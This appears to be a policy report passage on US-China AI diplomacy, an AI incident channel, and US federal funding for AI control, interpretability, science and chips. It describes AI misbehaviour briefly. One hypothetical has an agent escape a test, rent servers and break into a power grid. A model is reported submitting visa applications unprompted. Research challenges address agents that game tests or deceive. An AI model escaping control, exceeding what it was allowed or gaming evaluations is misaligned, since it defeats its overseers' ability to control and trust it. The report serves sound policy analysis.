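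The omission of AI talks from the US fact sheet does not show that the Americans refused a dialogue. *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing* (Liu, 2026) compared the two governments' accounts and found that Washington promoted deals, while Beijing promoted a doctrine. AI talks would have fitted badly into a list of exports. The White House confirmed the dialogue four months later, which makes the Chinese account of the May meeting more credible. Even so, Americans who relied on the fact sheet that spring would not have known that the subject had come up.

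Treasury Secretary Bessent and US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer then met Chinese Vice-Premier He Lifeng in New York on 20 September, a few days before Xi's state visit. This time the American side emphasised AI more than the Chinese side did. Despite its headline, Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) is about trade and gives AI one sentence at the end. Bessent concentrated on creating an incident channel, according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). Stan's *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026) reports that the Americans proposed a system of alerts for AI incidents that threaten national security.

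At the White House on 24 September, Xi said the two countries should draw on each other's strengths in AI "rather than guard against each other" and jointly prevent misuse, according to Hindustan Times' *‘Respect, fairness, reciprocity’*. Trump also wanted to keep talking about AI, but CNA's *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* notes that he had repeatedly dismissed fears that AI could threaten humanity, while Xi said the technology must develop under human control.

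The governments' accounts of the outcome nearly match. Both reported a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a bilateral channel for incidents. The differences are small:

- The White House called it the U.S.-China Super Intelligence Dialogue and announced that both leaders had agreed to use that term. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) calls it the China-U.S. AI Dialogue and lists no agreement about terms.
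- The White House promised the next exchange "by November 2026", in the wording quoted by The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). China promised it in November.

Both sides referred to the "next" exchange, so they were evidently counting an earlier conversation, probably the one in New York. This leaves it unclear what qualifies as an exchange. If a few hours on AI during trade talks count, the leaders' conversation in November might too, and the two governments could keep to the dialogue's schedule without any AI specialist attending. The Korea Times took the promise to refer to the leaders' next meeting.

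The White House also limited the scope of the dialogue. Michael Kratsios, the President's science adviser, wrote that it must not "drift toward global governance". Under that condition, the two countries can still exchange warnings and technical advice, but they are unlikely to agree to a treaty that limits how either trains its models.

### Bessent's account of 10 November

Bessent gave the fullest American description of the talks in a speech in New York on 10 November, nine days before the leaders met in Shenzhen. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he said the dialogue was meant to guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He expected the two countries to share good practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command of the technology.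 He also confirmed that they had agreed on a direct channel for alerting each other to serious incidents.

The point about testing is the most concrete. An American evaluator could share a method for testing AI agents in a simulated company network, and a Chinese developer could use it on its own models without either side handing over a model or its weights. But the two sides could instead discuss how to test whether models help people make nerve agents, and Bessent did not specify which dangers he meant. He was also describing what he expected, so his speech is weak evidence that anyone has exchanged anything.

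### New chip restrictions and the Shenzhen meeting

On Monday 16 November, the Commerce Department restricted remote access to advanced American chips. Chinese companies that couldn't legally buy the chips had been able to rent time on them in data centers abroad, and the new rules were meant to prevent this. China's foreign and commerce ministries objected, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The next day China warned of countermeasures if the United States went ahead.

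Trump and Xi met anyway on 19 November, for about an hour, on the sidelines of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. China's account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), reports that Xi called for the two countries to coordinate against AI's safety risks and ensure that AI "always remains under human control". This is the closest either leader came in these talks to naming loss of control. Xinhua attributes the words only to Xi, reports no reply from Trump on the subject, and does not mention the chip restrictions or military AI.

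Bessent gave the American account to CNBC the next day, saying that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* points out that no written statement after the talks included this agreement. The 2024 nuclear statement is better documented because both governments put it in writing.

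Bessent's wording also leaves the scope uncertain. He first spoke of "any military decisions", then of "major military actions" and "major" operations. An air defense system that fires at incoming missiles without waiting for its crew would conflict with the first wording, but the narrower wording would probably allow a small group of drones to choose their own targets. A human who approves every machine recommendation within two seconds is "involved" under either wording. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington research institute, told VOA that without clear limits, commanders could come to rely on such recommendations under the pressure of war.

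In his speech to the APEC summit, Trump said AI was "almost completely good" but had some bad elements that people have to watch, and he rejected "any form of globalist regulation". That position is consistent with Kratsios's earlier limit on the dialogue and still allows for the incident channel, which involves no regulation.

The chip rules show that the US government was willing to annoy China in the same week as a summit. They are meant to slow a competitor and its military, and do not address whether an AI system obeys the people running it. They arguably also reduce the risk of loss of control, because Chinese companies with fewer chips will take longer to build very capable models. But they may also encourage those companies to test less to save time and money, and they give Beijing a reason to withhold cooperation. Bessent said in an interview that competition would not affect the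 military understanding, but he also argued that an American lead was the best defense against "dangerous" Chinese models. China's delegation had complained about restrictions as early as Geneva, so it was less inclined to separate chip restrictions from the talks. It still went ahead with the Shenzhen meeting, which is modest evidence that the talks can survive a dispute over chips.

### Agreed, announced or working

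The table covers the 2024 nuclear statement and the 2026 items, including two that are easy to mistake for AI safety measures. It gives their status as of late November 2026.

| Item | Status | Main concern |
|---|---|---|
| Human control over the use of nuclear weapons | Both governments affirmed it in 2024; no means of checking | Military use |
| Regular AI dialogue | Both governments agreed to it; no known session apart from trade talks and summits | Not specified; could include loss of control |
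| Incident channel | Both governments agreed to it; design unsettled | Misunderstanding, and loss of control if it covers runaway agents |
| Exchange of testing practices | Bessent said he expected it | Misuse or loss of control |
| Human involvement in military decisions | Bessent announced it; not in any written statement | Military use |
| Memorandum on military crisis communication | The two militaries agreed to conclude one | Misunderstanding between armed forces |
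| Board of Trade | Held its first meeting on 13 November | Trade |

The Board of Trade is a useful comparison because Trump and Xi chartered it in Beijing in May 2026, on the same visit at which, by China's account, they agreed to the AI dialogue. It held its first meeting by video six months later, and its working group on agriculture was due to meet for the first time soon afterwards, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. The newspaper reported that the two sides had agreed "in principle to explore" the AI incident mechanism, which is weaker than the White House's claim that they had agreed to establish it. On the day of the Shenzhen meeting, Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA para manter a IA* reported that officials were to define the details in the coming days.

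In late November, the trade talks were further along than the AI talks, which had produced little more than announcements. That doesn't prove that either government cares less about AI, because tariffs are easier to negotiate. George Chen of The Asia Group, a consultancy, told The Straits Times that the two sides may want to build trust by starting with something easy, such as farm trade.

Diplomatic records are good evidence of what leaders pay attention to, because the two presidents have little time together and someone chose to use part of it to discuss AI. The records also show what each government wants to be seen supporting. They are poor evidence of the talks' effects, because a leader can call for human control of AI without giving up money, chips or a single model release. Stronger evidence would be a government accepting some harm to itself, for example by warning its main rival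 about an embarrassing failure at one of its own companies.

The choice of negotiators is mixed evidence of how much priority the two governments gave AI risk. In 2026, two presidents and a Treasury secretary gave the subject their attention, and they were far more senior than the Geneva delegations. However, Bessent and He are their countries' chief trade negotiators, while the officials in Geneva worked on technology and had a whole day with nothing else on the agenda.

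### How an incident channel might work

The channel is the item most likely to help with loss of control. Suppose an agent escapes from a test at an American company, rents servers in several countries, and starts breaking into a Chinese electricity company's computers. Chinese officials trace the attack to American addresses. Without a warning, they might reasonably conclude that the American government was attacking their power grid. With a working channel, American officials could explain what had happened, which would help prevent a misunderstanding. They could also send the agent's known addresses and methods and ask China to shut down any Chinese servers it was using, which would help people regain control of it.

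This would depend on several questions that had no public answer in November. Berkowitz notes that it is unclear which incidents would justify using the channel and what each side would have to disclose. The American government would also need to learn of the escape quickly, and a company that reports late could delay a warning from either government. Anthropic took until October 2026 to disclose the visa applications that its model had begun submitting in May, and no law required it to report faster.

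Getting the other government to believe a message is harder, because a government that really had attacked the power grid could also use the channel to blame an escaped agent. Chinese officials would want evidence, such as the agent's records, but the company might refuse to share them because they reveal how its model works. The two countries could reduce this problem by agreeing before any attack on what evidence to send.

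Some people have compared the channel to the Cold War hotline between Washington and Moscow. The American and Soviet governments specified the cable route and the equipment at each end in their agreement of 20 June 1963, and the line opened 71 days later. The 2026 announcement contained no such details, and 70 days had passed by 4 December. However, the Soviet and American negotiators had settled the technical questions before signing, so the slower pace in 2026 is not yet a sign of failure.

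An existing line may also go unanswered. After the US military shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defense minister refused a call from his American counterpart. The military memorandum in the table is meant for crises like that one, but it might not help with an escaped AI agent, because the people who understand the agent work at a company rather than in the military.

### Whether the 2026 talks will last

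The 2024 dialogue consisted of one session and had no successor for two years. The revived talks have already involved more meetings, but they depend heavily on the two presidents, who like to negotiate with each other in person. Sun Chenghao, a researcher at Tsinghua University in Beijing, told The Straits Times that frequent summits become valuable when they build enough capacity that presidents need to step in less.

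The first good sign would be a session with its own date and agenda, attended by people who test AI models. A written definition of an incident and a named office on each side would be better, because officials could then use the channel without asking their presidents. A practice alert would show that the channel works. The strongest evidence would be a real warning that led the other government to act, though both governments might keep it secret.

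Two events soon after the period covered here would test the talks: the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, where Trump and Xi expected to meet for the fourth time in 2026, and the end of their trade truce on 10 January 2027. If the truce collapses but officials still hold an AI session that spring, the talks will have continued without the trade deal they began with.

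## Federal research money for interpretability and control

Federal agencies had about $3.9 billion for AI research in fiscal 2024. Among the grants that are easy to find, those that most clearly concern understanding and controlling AI systems total about $29 million over several years, and some of that money is private. The main new federal program, AI Forge, had no publicly listed awards by late November 2026.

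### The three fields

Interpretability researchers try to work out what happens inside a model. If an AI agent deleted a company's backup files, a researcher would look for the internal signals that led to the deletion, then alter one and see whether the agent still deleted the files. Such methods might one day show that a model behaves well only because it has recognized a test.

Control researchers look for ways to keep a model within limits even if it misbehaves. They might cut off the model's internet access, have a second program check each of its actions, and require a person to approve any deletion.

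A robust AI system behaves reliably even when its inputs are unusual or designed to fool it. A few stickers on a stop sign can make an image-recognition system that isn't robust mistake it for another sign. Most robustness research concerns attackers and accidents, though an agent that behaves unpredictably in unfamiliar situations is also harder to control.

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds high-risk research for the Pentagon, uses "control" more broadly. *AI Forge* (2026), its guide for university researchers, applies the word to any technique for building systems that "reliably execute human intent". That could include ordinary work on getting a product to follow instructions, so money labeled "AI control" may not be for containing agents that misbehave.

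### What the Action Plan asked for

The July 2025 Action Plan has a section on these three fields. According to the passage Breaking Defense quotes, developers often can't explain why a language model produced a particular output, which makes the technology hard to use where lives are at stake. So at least part of the White House's concern was getting the military to use more AI.

| Recommendation | Agencies named | Known progress by 4 December 2026 |
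|---|---|---|
| A research program | DARPA to lead, with the testing center and the National Science Foundation | AI Forge, announced in June 2026; no public awards |
| Priority in the next national AI research plan | None | No new plan known |
| A hackathon to test AI systems | Defense, Energy, Commerce, Homeland Security and others | None known |

None of the three measures came with a funding amount, a deadline or a named official. The research program has the firmest wording, because "Launch a technology development program led by DARPA" makes one agency responsible for a recognizable result. A research plan, by contrast, can give a subject "priority" without anyone spending more on it.

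### AI Forge

DARPA held a workshop in January 2026 with eight leading AI companies and chief AI officers from more than 15 military and intelligence agencies. They agreed on 15 research challenges, five for each field. On 1 June DARPA and the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds much of the country's university research, announced AI Forge and asked universities what they could contribute. Nearly 130 responded, according to DARPA's *AI Forge* web page.

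Several of the challenges concern loss of control, though they don't use the term. One is to develop secure sandboxes, the closed environments in which developers run agents. Its description tells researchers to assume that the agent inside may not be trustworthy, since its learned goals may differ from what its operator wants, and gives the example of an AI scientist that "exhibits rogue behavior". Another is to find ways to correct or pause an agent while it is running. A third is to develop tests that agents can't game by recognizing that they are being tested, including tests for deception and for goals that drift over time. This is more specific than anything in the testing center's public list of duties.

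Other challenges have little to do with interpretability or control. They include tracing where a system's software components came from, resisting poisoned training data, and checking scientific results that human experts can no longer judge. DARPA also assumes that the benefits of systems that keep learning after deployment outweigh the risks. Such systems may be harder to control, because an agent could behave differently months after passing its tests. DARPA's challenge on these systems is about enemies corrupting the learning process.

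DARPA's guide describes the three fields as underfunded because the military's needs offer companies no quick profit. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington research group, made a similar case in June 2025, calling for federal funding of interpretability and robustness work that companies lack commercial reasons to do or publish. AI companies have their own reasons to keep agents under control, and some employ large teams to study how, so federal money will add most where companies are doing little. Joe O'Brien of IAPS, another research group, welcomed the Action Plan's program in 2025 but wanted it to take on neglected problems such as interactions between many agents. AI Forge has one challenge on groups of agents, though it mainly concerns enemies who take over some of them.

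GovSignals, which runs the program's online platform, explains the application process in *About AI Forge*. A university submits one five-page abstract on one challenge. A governing council invites some teams to a "Pitch Day" and picks the winners. Riverside Research, a nonprofit, negotiates the contracts. Each project lasts 12 months, and its leader must spend at least a fifth of their time on it. Universities are expected to release their results under permissive open-source licenses, so any developer, including one in China, could use a better sandbox. National laboratories can't take part, which rules out the ten that joined the TRAINS taskforce in 2024.

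The short projects suit some challenges better than others. A team could build and attack a sandbox in a year, but it will probably take longer to find out which internal mechanisms cause a large model's decisions and to show that the answer holds under stress.

### How much AI Forge might cost

Neither DARPA's guide nor its web page gives a total for the program. In its June request for information, *AI Forge Program* (2026), DARPA expected to make "several" awards a year, each of $750,000 to $3 million or more. The first round later set a limit of $1.5 million per project. At that limit, four awards a year would cost $6 million and ten would cost $15 million. The limit excludes cloud computing or model credits, which teams estimate separately, so the full cost of a project could be considerably higher. It is unclear who would pay the difference.

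The first round had closed by 27 August. Around then, the platform listed 129 institutions and no active projects. By 25 November it showed nine new challenges for a second round, in GovSignals' *Accelerating AI breakthroughs for national security*, but still no awards. The lack of listed awards is only moderate evidence that DARPA had made none, because the page was out of date in other ways and still listed a schedule as due on 23 October.

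One of the new challenges is to "Control Autonomous R&D and Experimentation". This seems close to the item about AI that builds other dangerous AI in Biden's rescinded memorandum. The subject may therefore survive as a research topic, though it is no longer in the center's orders.

AI Forge also shows why counting policies is a poor way to measure effort. Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026) reports publicly verifiable progress on more than half of the plan's 103 recommendations by 27 August. A workshop, a guide and a website count as verifiable progress, and DARPA carried out the plan's recommendation when it launched the program, 11 months after the plan came out. But 16 months after the plan came out, no university was publicly known to have received any of the program's money.

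Whether AI Forge counts as a caution measure or as spending to accelerate AI is also debatable. Much of the research would help people contain agents, but DARPA hypothesizes that it can "accelerate the adoption of AI innovations by industry and federal agencies". A military that trusts its agents more will use them more, possibly in places where a failure would do greater harm.

### The research plan and the hackathon

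The latest national AI research plan seems to be the Biden administration's *National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan 2023 Update*, from the National Science and Technology Council. The Trump administration was working on a replacement in mid-2025, but there is no clear sign that it published one.

In September 2025, budget director Russell Vought and science adviser Michael Kratsios sent agencies a memo on research priorities for fiscal 2027, according to Axios' *AI and quantum lead White House research priorities* (2025). The memo lists interpretability, controllability, steerability and resistance to attack among the aims of AI research. It did not set aside any money, but agencies use such memos when they draw up their budget requests, so it may have had more practical effect than a long strategic plan would.

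It is unclear whether agencies ever held the hackathon, and no budget for one is known. The House Science Committee (2026) called Kratsios as a witness for a hearing on the Action Plan on 14 January 2026. Members could have asked about all three items there, but it is unclear whether any did. When he returned in July, the reported exchange on AI safety was about the testing center's budget.

### Grants that came before the Action Plan

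The best-known federal grant program on AI safety, NSF's Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, began in 2023, before the Action Plan. A learning-enabled system is any machine or program that contains a trained model, such as a self-driving car. NSF planned $20 million in funding, part of it from the private funders Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures, and the first awards that year totaled $10.9 million. The projects included work on generating dangerous traffic situations to test vehicles, keeping systems safe while they learn by trial and error, and the safety of generative AI. NSF had also invited proposals on inspecting the internal logic of models to find bad behavior that ordinary testing would miss.

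This program is good evidence that NSF took the subject seriously before most of the government did, but weaker evidence of federal spending, because some of the money came from philanthropists already worried about advanced AI. Much of the research was about vehicles and robots rather than agents that might evade their developers.

In 2024 NSF gave Northeastern University $9 million for the National Deep Inference Fabric, a computing service that lets researchers study the internal workings of large models they couldn't afford to run themselves. The grant is an unusually clear example of federal funding for interpretability.

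DARPA has mostly worked on robustness. Its Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception program was developing defenses against attackers who feed misleading inputs to a model, and a place to test those defenses, according to DARPA (2021). A newer program tests how well battlefield AI withstands attack, concentrating on "discriminative" AI, which sorts inputs into categories such as tanks and trucks. It does not include language models, according to DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025). The program may well protect soldiers, but it will reveal little about agents that act against their operators.

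The Energy Department's AI risk work is mainly about weapons. For fiscal 2025, Biden requested $37 million for the department's National Nuclear Security Administration to assess AI misuse and examine large language models, according to the Center for AI Policy. A larger, $455 million request combined AI for science with AI "safety, security, and resilience", including places to test foundation models, National Law Review reported. It is unclear from that description how much was for safety. The department's more recent AI effort, the Genesis Mission, is mainly about scientific discovery.

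Congress passed a full-year stopgap for 2025 instead of voting on these requests. The nuclear agency's funding for core AI research still grew by $19.9 million, from $60.0 million in fiscal 2024 to an estimated $79.9 million in 2025. If the $37 million was all new money and all counted as research, the agency could have provided it in full only by cutting other AI work.

### The government's own total

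The White House publishes a yearly crosscut, a table that totals research funding for one subject across many agencies. The figures below come from the National Science and Technology Council's *Networking and Information Technology Research and Development Supplement* (2026). NITRD, the federal program that produces the crosscut, defines core AI research as work mainly about AI. The next column shows the AI share of projects that agencies report under other subjects, such as robotics or data analysis.

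| Fiscal year | Core AI research | AI work under other subjects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024, actual | $2,237.0 million | $1,674.3 million | $3,911.3 million |
| 2025, estimated | $2,357.4 million | $1,833.9 million | $4,191.3 million |
| 2026, requested | $1,834.0 million | $988.8 million | $2,822.8 million |

The planned $20 million for Safe Learning-Enabled Systems and the $9 million for Northeastern add up to $29 million, which would have been about 0.7 percent of the fiscal 2024 total even if NSF had paid all of it that year. Ten AI Forge awards a year would be about 0.5 percent of the 2026 request.

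These percentages are closer to a minimum than an estimate because they leave out DARPA's robustness programs, the Energy Department's assessments and many ordinary university grants. The council lists "security and resilience" as one of six areas of AI research and mentions interpretability, controllability and steerability under it, but gives the area no budget line. If 5 percent of the core AI request went to that area, it would receive about $92 million, but no published data show whether 5 percent is too high or too low.

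The total is a poor measure of acceleration. About a third of the 2024 figure belongs to the National Institutes of Health (NIH), where much of the work is medical research that uses AI. The administration also asked for a third less for 2026 than agencies were estimated to have in 2025, with the biggest cuts at NIH and NSF. It was evidently trying to speed up AI by means other than research budgets.

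Trump sent the 2026 request to Congress on 2 May 2025, more than two months before the Action Plan came out. The council presents the request as support for the plan, but because of that timing it isn't evidence of how much the White House was willing to spend on the plan's research items.

Agencies' figures are less precise than their decimal places imply. In all three years, NIH counted as AI work about 40 percent of its large-scale data research and about 38 percent of its research on how people interact with computers. Such steady shares suggest that NIH applied fixed percentages instead of checking its grants each year. NIH accounts for more than half of the column for AI work under other subjects, so its rough estimates affect the whole table.

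NSF's figures also conflict. The crosscut lists $824.9 million for AI at NSF in fiscal 2024 and a request of $516.7 million for 2026, a sharp fall. NSF's own budget documents list $635.65 million and $655.23 million for the same years, a slight rise. On its AI web page, NSF puts the figure at "over $700 million each year".

### Counting grants by keyword

The federal budget has no separate line for interpretability or control, so some people estimate the spending by searching grant databases for keywords and adding up the results. These estimates can be too high or too low.

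Keyword searches for federally funded research on AI interpretability and control also return unrelated work. "Control" returns research on traffic lights and mosquitoes, "alignment" returns work on comparing DNA sequences, and "robust" is a common word in statistics. Adding "AI" to the search removes many of these results, but it still returns a model that explains to doctors why a patient might develop sepsis. That is interpretability research, but it may have no bearing on whether an agent obeys its operator. "Trustworthy AI" returns a $20 million institute led by the University of Maryland that studies, among other things, how the public can take part in designing AI.

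Counting partly relevant grants in full also inflates the total. If one of four aims in a $1.2 million grant concerns monitoring agents, a keyword count adds the full $1.2 million, when $300,000 would be fairer. Adding the full award for every year a grant is active also counts a four-year grant four times.

The same search misses relevant work that goes by other names. A mathematician who proves that a program can't exceed its permissions may call the work "formal verification", and an engineer who detects agents behaving strangely may call it "anomaly detection". The title of Northeastern's $9 million award doesn't include the word "interpretability". Classified research doesn't appear in public databases.

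For a better count, two people would read each abstract separately, decide what share of the money concerns loss of control, and publish their disagreements. The result would still depend on how applicants described their work, and a researcher seeking federal money in 2026 has good reason to describe a project on AI agents that disobey instructions as "mission assurance", the phrase DARPA uses.

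## Federal money for AI science, data centers, power and chips

The federal government supports the AI industry with research money, chip grants, loans to power companies, tax breaks, purchases of company shares and the use of federal land. The headline amounts are in the tens of billions of dollars, but much of the support for chips and power also serves other customers, and a loan costs the Treasury little if the borrower repays it. The largest AI research effort, the Genesis Mission, has a headline figure of more than $5 billion. Congress had not settled the mission's fiscal 2027 funding by 4 December 2026.

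The table gives only examples of each kind of support. The last column is a rough judgment based on what the money buys, because the government doesn't publish AI's share of most of these measures.

| Support | Amount | Date | Legal form | How much is for AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CHIPS Act factory incentives | $39 billion | August 2022 | Appropriation | Perhaps a tenth to a third |
| Chip factory tax credit | 35% of the investment, up from 25% | July 2025 | Tax relief | Unknown; covers all kinds of chips |
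| Energy Department AI models and AI for nuclear weapons work | $265 million | July 2025 | Appropriation | All |
| Shares in MP Materials, a rare earth miner | $400 million | July 2025 | Equity stake | Very little |
| Shares in Intel | $8.9 billion | August 2025 | Equity stake, mostly paid for with chip grants | A small part |
| Restart of a Pennsylvania nuclear reactor | $1 billion | November 2025 | Loan | Most |
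| New reactor designs | $3.1 billion | January 2026 | Reallocated funds | At most a fifth to a half |
| Southern Company power plants and lines | $26.5 billion | February 2026 | Loans | Part; no published share |
| Genesis Mission | More than $5 billion | July 2026 | Mostly existing and future agency budgets, plus data and facilities | Nearly all, for use in science |
| Energy Department sites for data centers | No set amount | From July 2025 | Land access | Nearly all |

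### What the Genesis Mission's $5 billion consists of

Trump launched the Genesis Mission by executive order in November 2025 to speed up scientific research with AI. The Energy Department leads it and is building a platform to give researchers access to its supercomputers, datasets and AI models. In one project, the Department of Veterans Affairs would combine its health records and genetic data with the Energy Department's computers to train models that detect disease early. Other projects concern the power grid, space data and the design of nuclear weapon components. Another would detect biological threats, which could help against AI misuse. None of the challenges on the White House's July 2026 list is about keeping AI systems under control.

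The Genesis Mission had no defined budget at first. On 22 July 2026, the administration announced more than $5 billion for it. *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (White House, 2026) describes the sum as federal "commitments" from more than 15 agencies, consisting of research awards, funding opportunities, datasets and research facilities.

Those four things differ a lot as evidence of spending. An award is close to an obligation, while a funding opportunity is an invitation to apply for money that an agency may not yet have. A dataset may have been paid for years ago. In *Interior Highlights Scientific Leadership Supporting the Genesis Mission*, for example, the Department of the Interior offers scientific information and assessments of natural resources, which could be very useful to researchers without requiring new spending. UIDP's *3-Minute Read*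 (2026), a newsletter for universities and companies that work together, puts the word "commitments" in quotation marks.

The White House didn't divide the $5 billion by agency, but some agencies announced their own shares. The Energy, Defense and NASA figures below come from AIP's *The Week of July 27, 2026* (2026), a science policy newsletter from the American Institute of Physics. Mark Skinner, writing for the innovation group SSTI, reported those for NSF:

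- **Defense:** over $200 million in fiscal 2026 and over $1.3 billion in fiscal 2027
- **NSF:** $400 million over four years for 20 laboratories that researchers can run remotely with AI, $83 million for data centers and services for science, and a $100 million call for proposals on datasets
- **Energy:** over $250 million for research awards
- **NASA:** an estimated $100 million or more over the next few years

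These amounts add up to about $2.4 billion, a little under half of the $5 billion total. More than half of this is Defense Department money for fiscal 2027, which Congress had not yet appropriated. The rest of the $5 billion presumably includes spending by the National Institutes of Health and Veterans Affairs, but there is no public breakdown to check this against.

The Energy Department's first 278 projects seem to share about $293 million, not the "up to $5 billion" that Skinner reports. Skinner seems to have confused the department's awards with the total for all agencies. The Department of Energy's *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects Selected* (2026) links the projects to a $293 million call for applications. The largest project, on using AI to build and run nuclear plants, would receive $60 million over three years. AIP calls that about a fifth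 of the total for all 278, which fits $293 million but not $5 billion.

Even the $293 million was not final in July. The department had selected teams for negotiations, which it could cancel for any reason, according to its announcement.

### How much of it is new money

Science adviser Michael Kratsios told Congress that the $5 billion would come from NSF, NASA and other agencies. He said the same day that overall federal research funding was set to fall in 2027 (Kovac, 2026, *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research*). Most of the $5 billion will therefore probably come from agencies redirecting their budgets rather than from added funding.

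This could happen in two ways. NSF might fund an automated laboratory instead of a field study of wetlands, which would move money toward AI. Or NASA might count as AI spending a project it had already planned to fund, such as using AI to search telescope data, which would change only the label. The $5 billion total would not show the difference.

The administration asked Congress for a separate Genesis budget. Its fiscal 2027 request included $1.2 billion for a new Energy Department office for AI and quantum technology, which would oversee the program. Government Executive's *Cuts hit CISA, NIST and IRS in Trump's FY27 budget* calls this "new funding" that would support seven AI supercomputers at two national laboratories. But according to the Congressional Research Service's *Energy and Water Development* (2026), the money would come from unspent funds in the 2021 infrastructure law, which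 Congress had provided for other purposes.

In the same request, the administration proposed to cut the Energy Department's Office of Science, which funds much of the country's physics research, from $8.250 billion to $7.139 billion. The two changes nearly cancel out:

$1.200 billion − $1.111 billion = $0.089 billion.

Under the request, the office for AI and quantum technology and the Office of Science would together have had only $89 million more than the Office of Science had in 2026. The request is good evidence that the White House wanted to put AI ahead of other science, but much weaker evidence that it wanted to spend more on science and AI combined.

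FedScoop's *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding* reports that both chambers of Congress rejected the $1.2 billion request. The House Appropriations Committee's report neither funds nor mentions the new office. Senate appropriators released a draft in November that would cap Genesis work across three Energy Department offices at about $467.8 million. That is 39 percent of the request, and the final amount could be lower because the figure is a ceiling in a draft.

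Although appropriators rejected the new office, the House Appropriations Committee lists Genesis among the reasons for its plan to increase Office of Science funding to $8.525 billion. Its summary gives no separate amount for Genesis. Appropriators may have liked the research but not the new office, or the plan to pay for it with infrastructure money. Until they agree on a bill, the department continues at its 2026 funding level.

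The committee puts the House increase at $125 million, while the Congressional Research Service puts it at 3.3 percent, or about $275 million. The difference seems to arise because the committee's 2026 starting point includes $150 million of old infrastructure money that Congress moved to the Office of Science that year, and the Congressional Research Service's does not. *Congress Passes Fiscal Year 2026 Energy Funding Bill* (2026), a note from the law firm Holland & Knight, lists the transfer.

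Congress had already funded AI at the department before Genesis began. The tax and spending law of July 2025 provided $150 million for AI models for science and $115 million for AI in nuclear weapons work. These amounts are small compared with $5 billion, but Congress has appropriated them.

Darío Gil, the Energy Department official who directs Genesis, told FedScoop in November that the program was "limited by funding". He was lobbying for a larger budget, so he had a reason to stress the shortage, but his complaint would still be strange if the program had $5 billion in new cash to spend.

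### Why the Genesis figures cannot be added

The main figures in news reports are $5 billion from agencies, $2.5 billion from industry, the $1.2 billion request and the Senate's $467.8 million. Their sum, almost $9.2 billion, is not a meaningful total.

The $2.5 billion comes from private partners. Gil described it as contributions of computing resources and technology, according to MeriTalk's *Energy GENESIS*. FedScoop reports that it includes access to AI models and tokens, the small pieces of text by which AI companies bill for use of their models. Google, for instance, committed $40 million in tokens and cloud credits (Google Cloud, 2026). These are worth their list price to researchers who would otherwise have bought them, but they may cost Google much less to provide, especially if its computers would otherwise be idle. Google may also gain customers among researchers who get used to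 its tools.

It is also unclear how firm these pledges are. *Genesis Mission* (Myshatyn, 2026) describes the program's industry members as organizations that "intend to contribute" computing power, tokens, expertise or other support. In July, the Department of Energy put partner commitments at more than $800 million, including some direct funding. The $2.5 billion reported in November is probably an updated count that includes the $800 million, so adding the two would count the same pledges twice.

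The federal figures overlap as well. The Energy Department's $293 million call is part of the $5 billion. If Congress enacted the Senate's $467.8 million, some of it might pay for commitments that agencies had already announced. The $1.2 billion doesn't belong in a federal total because the request was rejected. GovConWire's *White House Commits Over $5B to Expand Genesis AI Mission* mentions a further $1 billion partnership with Japan, which doesn't belong in the total either unless it is clear how much each government will pay.

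The amounts also cover different periods, since NSF's $400 million is for four years, an average of $100 million a year, and the Senate's ceiling is for one. For fiscal 2026 alone, the firmest public amounts are the Energy Department's $250 million for awards and the $200 million that the Pentagon was "on track" to commit. Together that is at least $450 million, though the agencies may pay it out over several years. The total is higher if NSF, the National Institutes of Health and others made large awards that year.

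### Chip grants and company shares

The CHIPS and Science Act became law in August 2022, three months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. It provided $39 billion for incentives to build chip factories in the United States, mainly because lawmakers worried about chip shortages and dependence on Taiwan. Not all of this money counts as AI spending, although some of the factories now make AI chips.

The AI share varies from award to award. SK Hynix received up to $458 million for a plant in Indiana to package high-bandwidth memory, which goes mostly into AI processors. TSMC received up to $6.6 billion for factories in Arizona that make processors for Nvidia's AI systems and Apple's phones. GlobalFoundries received up to $1.5 billion, largely for chips used in cars, communications and defense.

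Counting all of SK Hynix's grant and half of TSMC's gives about $3.8 billion, or a tenth of the $39 billion. Counting both grants in full, plus about $6.2 billion for the memory maker Micron, gives about $13.3 billion, or a third. Neither is a proper estimate, since nobody knows what these factories will make over their lifetimes, but the range is more sensible than counting none or all of the money.

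The government can also convert grants into shares. In August 2025 it agreed to buy 9.9 percent of Intel for $8.9 billion, using $5.7 billion in CHIPS Act grants that Intel had won but not yet received and $3.2 billion from a separate program to make secure chips for the military. Adding the $8.9 billion to Intel's original CHIPS Act grants would therefore count $5.7 billion twice. Intel mainly makes chips for ordinary computers and servers, so only a small part of this support is for AI.

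Shares differ from grants because the government can sell them. Taxpayers could lose the full $8.9 billion purchase price of the Intel shares if the company fails, or make a large profit if the shares double in value and the government sells them.

The government has also taken stakes in mining companies. The Pentagon bought $400 million of preferred stock in MP Materials, which mines rare earths and makes magnets from them. The Energy Department took a 5 percent stake in Lithium Americas while renegotiating a loan to the company. Data centers use some magnets in hard drives and fans, and some lithium in backup batteries, but most of these materials go into motors, weapons and electric cars. Counting the mining stakes as AI spending would therefore inflate the total.

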